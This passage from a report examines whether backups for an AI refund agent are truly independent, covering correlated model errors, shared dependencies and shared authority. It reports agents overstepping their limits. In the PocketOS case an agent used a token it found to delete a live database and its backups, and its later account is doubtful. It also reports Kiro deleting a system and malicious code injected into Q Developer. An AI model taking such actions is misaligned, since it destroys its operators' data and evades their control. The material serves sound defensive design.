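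This result also explains why Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe the problem. In the example, the programs never fail together on simple claims but often do on awkward ones. If gift cards become more popular, the chance of joint failure rises even though neither program has changed.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every program comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a manager instead requires the teams to work in different ways, for instance with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

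P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the claims that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose the shop keeps its existing program and commissions another that uses a very different method. For each method, 2% of claims are still awkward and half of these are processed wrongly, but only a quarter of the awkward claims, or 0.5% of all claims, are awkward for both. Joint errors then fall from 0.5% of claims to 0.005 × 0.5² = 0.125%. When one program is wrong, the other is wrong 12.5% of the time instead of 50%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If the two methods had no awkward claims in common, there would be no joint errors.

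Littlewood and colleagues think that using different methods will usually help at least a little, but they see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will be hard for a given method. A manager who wants diversity may also have to accept a worse program. If the unusual method produces many more errors, the pair can be less reliable than two programs written with the better method.

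Tests of actual fallbacks suggest that they help, but much less than fully independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment with professional programmers in which a second program took over when a check rejected the first one's result, preventing about 70% of the failures that the first program alone would have caused. They also cite records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, in which two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines survived 82% of software failures. Many software faults appear only when a machine is in an unusual state, and the other machine was often in a different state. An identical standby may therefore be quite useful against a crash or a memory leak, but it won't help when the system misreads a returns policy, because both copies will make the same mistake every time.

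Cost has always been the main objection to writing the same program several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced that cost and people have begun to experiment with many versions of one specification. But even programmers who think alike are different people, so Eckhardt and Lee's assumption of one population may be rather optimistic when a single model writes all the versions.

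### How regulators assess diversity

Nuclear regulators have to decide how much credit to give a design with diverse channels. A reactor's protection system often has two, each with its own sensors and computers, and either one can shut the reactor down. Littlewood and colleagues say that engineers have to measure the reliability of the pair. Even if each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, they say, an applicant can't argue from diversity alone that the pair fails once in a million.

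Regulators accept much less ambitious figures for software. The software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. A later study found that one in 1,000 would still leave the overall risk tolerable, and the UK regulator accepted that figure. This software is among the most carefully examined in the country, so a shop should be suspicious of any supplier that claims a lower failure rate for an AI standby.

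Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems that people often confuse when they discuss digital controls at nuclear plants. In the first, redundant channels fail together because their software has the same fault. In the second, one digital system fails and disables several other pieces of equipment that depend on it. US requirements for diversity aim mainly at the second problem. Ma and colleagues say that analysts should include each of these dependencies explicitly in their model of the plant, rather than cover them with a general factor like β. Then, when a digital controller fails in the model, every pump and valve it controls fails too.

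Civil aviation has no uniform answer either. According to Littlewood and colleagues, its guidelines let a manufacturer claim credit for diverse software only if it demonstrates the benefit. Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340, although certification didn't rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the software teams apart would have limited their conversations with the system engineers, which help catch mistakes in the requirements. The shop would face the same choice if it asked two teams to turn its returns policy into software. Keeping the teams apart may reduce the number of mistakes they share, but it also gives them fewer chances to discover that the policy is ambiguous.

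### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

Explicit dependencies matter because engineers often don't know about them until something breaks. On 11 December 2024, a small change at OpenAI took down ChatGPT, its video generator Sora and the interface through which other companies use its models. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes how this happened and why the fix took more than four hours.

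OpenAI ran its services on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, a program that assigns work to machines. Each cluster had a control plane for administration and a data plane that did the work for users. The data plane was supposed to keep running if the control plane failed, but services found each other through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, and DNS relied on the control plane.

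That afternoon, engineers began installing a new service to collect measurements from the control planes. They had tried it on a test cluster the day before without trouble. But the service ran on every machine in a cluster, and each machine sent the control plane requests that took more work to process as the cluster grew. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines sent these requests at once and overwhelmed the control plane.

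Users noticed nothing at first, because each machine kept a temporary copy of the addresses it had looked up. The installation continued while these copies expired over about 20 minutes. Services could then no longer find each other. The machines also sent a flood of new lookups, which put even more load on the control planes.

OpenAI's monitoring sent alerts at 3:13 p.m., and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, just as customers began to notice. They knew they only had to remove the new service. But removing it required access to the control plane, which the fault had overloaded so badly that it couldn't respond.

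To regain access, they simultaneously made clusters smaller to reduce the number of requests, blocked network access to the administrative interface to stop new requests, and gave the control-plane servers more capacity to work through the backlog. Together these measures restored enough access to remove the service. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m., 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38. Some clusters recovered slowly because many services restarted at once and all tried to download what they needed.

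A faster diagnosis would have saved three minutes at most, so an AI agent's speed at searching for evidence would hardly have helped. The agent would also have needed the overloaded control plane to make the repair, and if it had used one of OpenAI's own models, it might not have been running at all. OpenAI said afterwards that it would build emergency ("break-glass") access to the control plane and make the data plane less dependent on the control plane. It also planned to test whether the data plane could run without the control plane, and to deliberately roll out bad changes to check that its systems would detect and reverse them.

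In *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, Mauskop (2024) says, drawing on his work at the hosting company Render, that Kubernetes DNS servers need the control plane when they start but not for each lookup. A DNS server that keeps running during a control-plane outage can answer from memory, but one that restarts can't come back. Render's engineers discovered this in January 2022, when they rebooted overloaded control-plane machines and took down the DNS servers that happened to be on them. Mauskop suspects that something similar happened at OpenAI, because a common installation tool puts DNS on control-plane machines by default.

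Render then moved its DNS servers to other machines. In May 2024, a measuring service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes at once, much as at OpenAI, but customers' services kept running. This is only one case, but fairly direct evidence that removing a single dependency can turn a general outage into a minor one.

A primary that has been running for months may no longer need half the things it needed to start. A standby that has been switched off needs all of them, and it has to start in the middle of an outage.

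### Tracing the shop's dependencies

The shop can trace its dependencies by asking what each step of the runbook needs in order to work, and then what each of those things needs. To send claims to the rules-only mode, for example, an employee logs in to an administration page with a code sent to their phone. The company that sends the codes rents machines in the same cloud region as the refund agent. No diagram of the refund system would include that company, but if the region fails, the agent stops and nobody can log in to replace it.

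Eight kinds of dependency seem worth checking, and the shop might find something like this:

| Dependency | How the agent and its fallback could share it | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Both standbys run in the agent's data centre | Move one to another site |
| Network | The office and the agent reach the payment system over one connection | Work through the staff queue over a mobile connection for an hour |
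| Name lookup | The rules-only mode finds the claims database through the agent's DNS servers | Block those servers in a test and start the rules-only mode from cold |
| Sign-in | Employees and the agent's tools use the same login service | Keep a break-glass account that works without it |
| Cloud provider | The second model's supplier rents machines from the agent's cloud | Ask the supplier where the model runs, and put the answer in the contract |
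| Software | The agent and the rules-only mode read order histories with the same library | Update one a week before the other |
| Data | Both rely on the warehouse's record of returned parcels | Compare a sample with the courier's records |
| Staff | Only the engineer who maintains the agent knows how to replace it | Have a colleague carry out the runbook while the engineer is away |

Some of these remedies are cheap. Others may cost more than they are worth, and the shop can use its records of past outages to decide. Suppose the agent was down for 88 hours last year. Its model provider caused 50 of them, the cloud region 20, the login service eight and the shop's own updates to the agent ten. If the rules-only mode runs in the same region and employees start it through the same login service, it would have been unavailable for 28 of those hours. A 5% chance of an unrelated failure in each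 of the other 60 hours adds about three more. The shop would have had no automatic way to decide claims for about 31 of the 88 hours, or 35%.

Moving the rules-only mode to another provider, with its own login, would reduce that to about four and a half hours. At 250 claims an hour, about 6,600 fewer claims a year would have to wait, and the shop can weigh that against the extra rent. This kind of calculation is cruder than the correlation formula, and one year's outages may be a poor guide to the next. But it uses only facts the shop can look up, and it shows which dependency is worth paying to remove.

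The shop's list covers only the hours when the agent is down, though. When the agent is running and misreads the returns policy, separate power and logins make no difference. The rules-only mode will do better only if the person who wrote its rules understood the policy. Versions 8 and 20 in Knight and Leveson's experiment had different authors at universities on opposite sides of the country, and they would probably have counted as a safe pair on a list like the shop's.

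## Is a second AI model an independent backup?

The shop's second model only has to be running to cover an outage at the refund agent's provider. If the agent is misreading the returns policy, the second model also has to read the policy correctly, and using a separate provider doesn't guarantee that.

During an outage, shared mistakes do the shop very little harm. If the second model gets exactly the same 1% of claims wrong as the agent, the shop makes as many mistakes as on any other day and keeps processing claims. It could even rent the same model from another company, if the developer lets others run it. The backup works only if the new supplier doesn't depend on whatever has failed. The agent's own provider caused 50 of the shop's 88 hours of downtime, so even a second provider in the same cloud region could have covered more than half of them.

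An agent that is wrong is harder to replace. Developers train their models on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same older model, and test on the same questions. Choosing another vendor therefore removes only some of what two models share, as Ghanem points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an article about AI systems that write, defend and test software. The remaining similarities matter more if the models are often wrong about the same cases.

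### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong answers, so they would have agreed a third of the time if they had chosen among them at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly have ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

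Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Also, if the answer key contains an error, two models that answer correctly will appear to share a mistake.

Choosing models from different developers reduced shared errors only modestly. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect there. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts about 13.5 points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy about 5. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the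 questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

In a task more like the shop's, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of average-accuracy models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human raters, because when a rater has an unusual opinion, all the models will seem to err together.

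The shop needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the agent is wrong. The multiple-choice measure wouldn't help much with this, because a refund claim is mostly a choice between paying and refusing, and two models that both get it wrong will usually make the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes account of every answer, right or wrong:

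similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If each is right on 90% of four-option questions, both are right on 81% and both pick the same wrong answer on another 0.3% (0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓), so the expected figure is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.087 / 0.187, or about 0.46. Independent models would score 0, and models that always agree would score 1. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.)

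Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with other developers' models in the same group. On two sets of hard questions, more accurate models were more similar. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, the kind a shop would rent. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

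They also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. If the shop uses its second model to check the agent's decisions, that model will probably approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

### Can an operator choose models that fail differently?

Both of these studies used models that are now old. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including much newer ones, and looked for a way to predict which pairs would fail together. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. The researchers then measured how different the models' writing was, using a compression program, which shrinks a file by finding repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed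 size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, then:

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two texts each compress to 1,000 bytes and the joined text to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. Texts with more patterns in common have a smaller distance. Two texts can seem close just because they use the same characters equally often, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the bytes shuffled and removed the part of the distance that character frequencies explained. They call the remainder inferred generative-process diversity and treat it as a sign of how much the processes that produced the texts differ.

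They compared this distance with the models' answers to ten other sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one was wrong. They corrected this for chance and for how often the other 36 models gave those wrong answers. Pairs with more distant writing tended to share fewer failures. The average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the models' answers were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten sets, but clearly different from zero on only four.

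The effect is modest, since a correlation of that size accounts for roughly 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank. The corrected rate of shared failure, which would be zero by chance, fell from 0.167 in the closest band of pairs to 0.086 in the most distant. Even the most distant models therefore failed together more often than they would by chance. Differences in meaning did not help predict shared failure, with rates of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends. A shop that reads a few answers from each model and finds that they say different things has learned very little about whether the models will fail together.

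Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing distant models makes a combined system more reliable. Their method might help the shop draw up a shortlist, but the shop would still need to test the models on its own claims.

### Programs written by different models

Writing code is somewhat closer to operational work than answering multiple-choice questions, and tests can show exactly which inputs a program gets wrong. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

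On a million further cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

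If an operator had replaced one of the 21 faulty programs with another chosen at random, the replacement would have been flawless 57% of the time (27 of the other 47). A faulty replacement would often have fixed none of the original's failures. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a more varied test, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then had groups of the remaining programs decide each answer by majority vote. They compared how much voting improved on single programs with how much it would have improved if the programs had failed independently.

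Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the possible gain in reliability, and groups of five achieved 44%. Reliability rose from 88% for single programs to 91% for groups of five, which implies that five independent programs would have reached about 95%. When one model wrote all the programs, groups of three achieved only 27% of the possible gain. Using different prompts made hardly any difference, so the shop shouldn't expect much from a "second opinion" from the same model with new instructions.

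In groups of three, pairing GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the possible gain, the largest share of any pairing. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS was right 98% of the time by itself, while the most accurate pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, was right 97% of the time. An operator that can identify its best model in advance may do better to use that model for everyday work and keep the other in reserve than to combine their votes.

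Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, whereas Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found the opposite trend. The kind of task may explain the difference. Many of the weaker models' programs failed through simple slips, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with one such fault, and the strongest models wrote none. Once a model avoids the common slips, its remaining failures may be more unusual. However, none of the twelve models was among the largest available, so it is unclear whether today's best models share more errors or fewer.

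A low count of shared failures can also mislead. When Nogueira and colleagues read 34 faulty programs for one problem, they found 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most came from the same mistake, which was to use overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of how the values were arranged in it. If two models failed on different test claims, the shop could similarly overlook that both had misinterpreted the same clause of the policy.

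### Different models reading the same record

Even unrelated models will fail together if they rely on the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies systems in which several AI reviewers must approve an action. It uses the term "epistemic fault domain" for the group of reviewers that a single upstream fault, such as a corrupted database or an outdated measurement, can reach.

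At the shop, the agent and the second model both check the warehouse's record of returned parcels. Suppose the record is wrong for 0.5% of claims, because a faulty scanner marks parcels as returned when they aren't, and each model also misjudges 1% of the remaining claims, independently of the other. Both models are then wrong on

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0051

of all claims, or about 31 a day, and 30 of those come from the record. Replacing the second model with one that never misjudges a claim would prevent only the other one.

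The shop would gain far more by giving the second model different evidence. If that model used the courier's delivery data instead, and the data was wrong equally often but on unrelated claims, each model would be wrong on about 1.5% of claims. Both would be wrong on 0.022% of claims, which is between one and two a day.

He and Yu measure this kind of protection by the smallest number of upstream faults that can reach enough reviewers to approve an action. Suppose a large refund needs approval from two of three models. If all three read the warehouse record, the number is one, and it stays at one if the shop adds ten more models but still requires only two approvals. If one model reads the warehouse record, another the courier's data and the third the customer's drop-off receipt, the number rises to two. But if the warehouse copies its record from the courier, the number falls back to one,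 because a single fault can reach two of the models.

The result depends on which faults the shop thinks to include. Three copies of one model with separate evidence score two if the shop counts only faulty records, but one if it also counts a fault in the model. He and Yu support their argument with proofs and simulations, which don't measure how often such failures happen in practice. A fault that reaches a reviewer won't always mislead it, since a model might detect something implausible, such as the warehouse scanning 300 parcels in the same second.

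Other kinds of standby have this weakness too. The rules-only mode pays small claims when the warehouse has scanned the parcel, so the faulty scanner would cause the same mistake there. Employees would probably make it too if they could see only the warehouse record.

### Older models, other models, rules and people

Every standby shares something with the refund agent, and each has its own cost in quality.

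| Standby | What it shares with the agent | When it is most useful | What the shop may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older version of the same model | Provider, much of its training, and probably many old misreadings | The latest update caused the fault | Some accuracy |
| Another provider's model | Public training text, and the shop's instructions and records | The provider is down, or the mistake is peculiar to the agent's model | Consistency, and time spent adapting and testing instructions |
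| Fixed rules | The shop's records, and perhaps a wrong reading of the policy | The fault affects AI models in general | Decisions on all the complicated claims |
| People | The shop's records, an ambiguous policy, and the agent's view if they see it first | The claim is unusual, or the policy itself is the problem | Speed |

An older version of the same model is probably the least independent backup. In the Helm data of Kim and colleagues, two closely related Llama models picked the same wrong answer 97% of the time. An older version is still the obvious choice if the trouble began with Tuesday's update, since the shop knows how it performed on Monday. But if a change in the returns policy caused the trouble, the older version may misread the new wording too.

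Fixed rules can't pick up a model's misconceptions or follow instructions hidden in a customer's message, because they don't read the message. Ghanem argues that such tools are independent but limited in coverage, because they check only what someone wrote them to check. If the shop's rules can decide 40% of claims, the other 3,600 a day must be decided another way.

People and language models learn differently, so Ghanem expects a person's mistakes to overlap less with a model's than another model's would, though the overlap still needs to be measured for each pair. It also depends on how people work. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to think it was secure. In another study he cites, people relied less on an AI system's answer when they had to form their own judgement before seeing it. An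 employee who opens a claim and sees "recommended: refuse" is therefore a less independent check than one who sees only the evidence. The shop may not have enough employees to decide many claims this way.

### When an imperfect backup still helps

A second model can be worth having even if it shares many of the agent's mistakes. Ron and colleagues found that when their programs decided in groups of three, average failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed only 419 times. Shared mistakes remained, and at the 95th percentile groups did hardly better than single programs, failing 419 times rather than 429.

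In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) report a larger improvement from having a panel of different models review changes to computing systems. In tests of their own prototype, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, while a single model approved 18.5%. Some panel members could veto a change, which presumably helped. The comparison also left out ambiguous cases, where models may be most likely to make the same mistake.

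There is a limit to what more models can add. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups solve difficult problems, calculates that n voters with a correlation of γ between their votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Many votes can still cancel out errors as long as each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. But if 1% of claims involve something that misleads most models, such as a false warehouse record, a majority vote will get those claims wrong however many models take part.

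The shop can also use disagreement between the models as an alarm. Suppose the agent starts misreading 2% of claims, or 120 a day, and the second model repeats 90% of those mistakes. The second model is a poor backup, but if both models process every claim, they will disagree on 12 of the misread claims each day. The second model's own mistakes will cause other disagreements, so employees will have many to review. They may still notice within a few days that a dozen a day concern the same clause, instead of waiting two weeks for customers to complain.

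Whether to switch to the second model depends on the size of the problem as well as the overlap. Let a be the agent's usual error rate, d the extra errors from the new fault, b the second model's usual error rate, and s the share of the extra errors that it repeats. The shop's error rate is a + d if it keeps the agent and b + sd if it switches. Switching reduces errors if

s < 1 − (b − a)/d

With a = 1%, b = 1.5% and d = 2%, the second model is better as long as it repeats less than 75% of the new mistakes. If it repeats half, errors fall from 180 a day to 150. If the fault adds 20 percentage points to the error rate, the second model is better even if it repeats 97% of the new mistakes. But if the fault adds only 0.4 points, switching increases errors even if the second model repeats none of the new mistakes, because it is less accurate to begin with. This calculation treats every error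 as equally costly, so the shop would need to adjust it if, for example, the agent's new mistakes were all on expensive items.

The shop can estimate s before it switches by testing the second model on 100 claims that the agent has just got wrong. Employees first work out the right decisions from the courier's data and the policy itself. If the second model gets 20 of the claims wrong, the shop should switch. If it gets 90 wrong, the rules-only mode or the staff queue is probably a better choice. The estimate won't stay valid for long, because either provider may update its model, and Ghanem recommends measuring independence again after each update.

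## What happens when one authority controls both the system and its backup?

Suppose the shop keeps three copies of its claims database in three cities, and each copy has a 1% chance a year of falling victim to a fire or a disk failure. If these events are independent, the shop loses all three in the same year once in a million. But one administrator account manages all three, and there is a 0.5% chance a year that someone steals it or uses it to delete the wrong thing. The chance of losing every copy is then

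0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.005

or one in 200, and as with any common cause, further copies would barely reduce it. Against anything that happens through that account, the shop has one backup that happens to be in three places.

An account that controls both a system and its backup is easier to overlook than most shared causes of failure, because it doesn't appear on a map of data centres. It can also attract attackers. A thief who wants a ransom will look for the backups first, whereas holding backups doesn't make a data centre more likely to flood.

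### Why the holder matters

Companies gave employees too much authority long before AI agents existed. An agent with too much authority is riskier partly because it does more tasks. Suppose the shop uses a coding agent to maintain its refund software, and one maintenance task in 100,000 ends in a disastrous deletion, whether an engineer or the agent does it. An engineer who does ten such tasks a week has about a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster in a year. An agent that does 200 a day has a 52% chance (1 − 0.99999⁷³⁰⁰⁰). These rates are invented for illustration.

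An agent can also be deceived. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a hacker found a way to put malicious code into Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. The code instructed the assistant to delete data from customers' computers. Because it came through the assistant's own software, even customers who wrote careful instructions could have been at risk.

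An agent may also go beyond its task. Information Age describes a February 2026 preprint in which researchers gave agents access to file systems and email accounts, and some of the agents took destructive actions. Abdelwahab, who works for the hosting company Railway, argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He had a reason to stress the agent's role, since he was explaining how an agent had deleted PocketOS's database through Railway's own systems.

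### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he wrote a little over 30 hours later.

On Friday 24 April, a coding agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.

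To do that it needed permission, so it searched the files it could read and found an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account. The token was in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he didn't know it could do anything else, but Railway accepted it for every action in the account.

The agent then sent a single request to delete the volume. Railway's system did not require confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups inside it, so the request deleted both. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

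The agent had written rules against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to a model, and that the limits have to be built into the token and the system that receives the request. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model can produce text like this without understanding what it did, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The evidence for the token and the request is much stronger, because Railway confirms both.

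Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. When he wrote his post, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. By then PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old copy, and Crane had spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. On Monday 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete.

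Railway gives a different account of the backups. Abdelwahab says the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" for all customers, whether or not they set up their own backups. He says the deletion request spread to the backups and made them look unavailable on the customer's screen. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

The two accounts are compatible. Crane could see only what the dashboard showed him, and a backup he could neither see nor restore was no use to him that Saturday morning. The off-site copies presumably survived because no customer's token could reach them, which is also why PocketOS couldn't restore them itself and had to wait three days for Railway.

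Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions that a program requests directly, which used to happen immediately. The customer can cancel the deletion during that time. The same delay already applied to volumes deleted through the dashboard, and it now applies to the deletion of backups too.

Railway has done less about tokens. Crane says that its tokens can't be restricted by action, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens already existed, limited to a single workspace, a project or one environment within a project, and he promises only to make the choice clearer. But the tokens he lists differ in how much of the account they cover, and he doesn't mention which actions they allow. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented this deletion, but one meant for managing domains in the live environment might not have.

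Critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." His reply doesn't excuse leaving a powerful token in a readable file, but it describes the problem accurately. An agent's authority includes every credential it can find, so besides checking the permissions it granted, the shop has to search the files the agent can read for forgotten tokens.

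### Two versions of the Kiro incident

Amazon and its critics disagree about an earlier case. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people told the Financial Times that AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, and customers lost a service for 13 hours. The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and didn't require the engineers to get a second person's approval.

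Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but a misconfigured role gave the engineer "broader permissions than expected", according to Amazon's statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). Amazon says that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work, and that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. It also rejects the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident as entirely false.

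Narrower permissions would have helped whether the Financial Times's sources or Amazon is right. In the sources' account, the agent made a bad choice and had the permissions to carry it out. In Amazon's, somebody had broader permissions than anyone intended and an agent happened to use them. Better judgement by the agent would have helped only in the first case. Amazon's own remedy, a mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems, restricts authority without changing the agent's judgement.

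Neither side mentions a lost backup, so the Kiro incident is evidence of excessive authority over a live system but only indirect evidence about fallbacks. A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages at Amazon's online store. Amazon said that AI tools were involved in one incident but did not cause it, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting.

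### When the provider holds the authority

Even if a customer secures every token, its system and backup can still share an authority, because the hosting company can delete or suspend whatever it hosts. In May 2024, Google Cloud's software deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. No attacker or AI agent was involved. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google's staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. Because of the blank field, the system set a fixed term of one year. When the term ended, it deleted the private cloud without warning, because Google's software sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested.

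UniSuper (2024) said that it had duplicated its systems in two geographies and that the deletion removed both copies. Google later described the setup as one private cloud spread across two zones of a single region. Either way, the duplicates belonged to the same subscription and were deleted with it.

The data survived in backups outside the subscription. UniSuper credited copies held by another provider. Google credited third-party backup software and backups in its ordinary storage service, in the same region as the deleted private cloud. The deletion order didn't cover those nearby backups, so they survived even though a duplicate in another location was deleted. Even with these copies, Data Center Dynamics describes the outage as a week long. When services began to return on 9 May, members were due to see balances from 29 April at first, according to iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud,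 secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024).

Railway had the same problem as a Google Cloud customer on 19 May 2026, less than four weeks after the PocketOS deletion. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account. Railway also ran customers' programs on AWS and on its own machines, but the servers that direct internet traffic to those programs got their routes from a control plane on Google Cloud. When the servers' stored routes began to expire at 22:35 UTC, the programs became unreachable even though they were still running.

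By then Railway had its account back. Its staff had identified the suspension at 22:19, and Google had lifted it at 22:29. Railway could control its machines again, but they were still stopped and the disks were inaccessible. The last disks were ready at 23:54, traffic flowed again at 01:38, and the outage lasted about eight hours. GitHub, a code-hosting service that many Railway users log in through, added to the delay by limiting Railway's requests because so many arrived at once.

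Railway has decided to remove the dependency, spread its database over AWS and its own machines, and use Google Cloud only as a secondary. Its customers have a harder decision because InfoQ (2026) reports that Google hadn't publicly explained the suspension, which left outsiders little basis for judging how likely another one is. One customer told InfoQ's readers that it had already made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

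### Ways to separate authority

The most direct remedy is to give the backups their own account and administrator. The shop's platform administrator then runs the refund agent and the database, while a backup administrator with a different login runs the copies. Someone who steals or misuses the platform login can no longer use it to reach the copies. But the two accounts may still share a point of control. If both send password resets to the same mailbox, whoever controls that mailbox can take over both accounts. Often both also belong to a parent account, perhaps for the convenience of a single invoice, and its owner can close either one. Having two accounts with the same provider also doesn't help if the provider suspends the customer.

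Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted before a set date. In its strictest form, even the administrator can't override this. If PocketOS had kept its backups in such storage, the agent's request would not have deleted them. But the storage also preserves errors, such as two weeks of misread refund claims, and it doesn't guarantee that new copies keep arriving. Suppose the shop locks each midnight copy for 30 days, and a faulty agent turns off the nightly job on 1 June. The existing copies are safe while locked, but by early July every lock has expired. A separate alarm for missing copies would give the shop time to restart the job. The locks may also make it hard for the shop to honour a customer's request to erase personal data.

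Delayed deletion gives people time to object. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how Railway delays the deletion of volumes. When someone deletes a volume in the dashboard, Railway checks that the person is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the account has one set up. It then marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If one of them cancels the deletion, Railway restores the volume. If the process hits an error, the software clears the mark and reports the failure.

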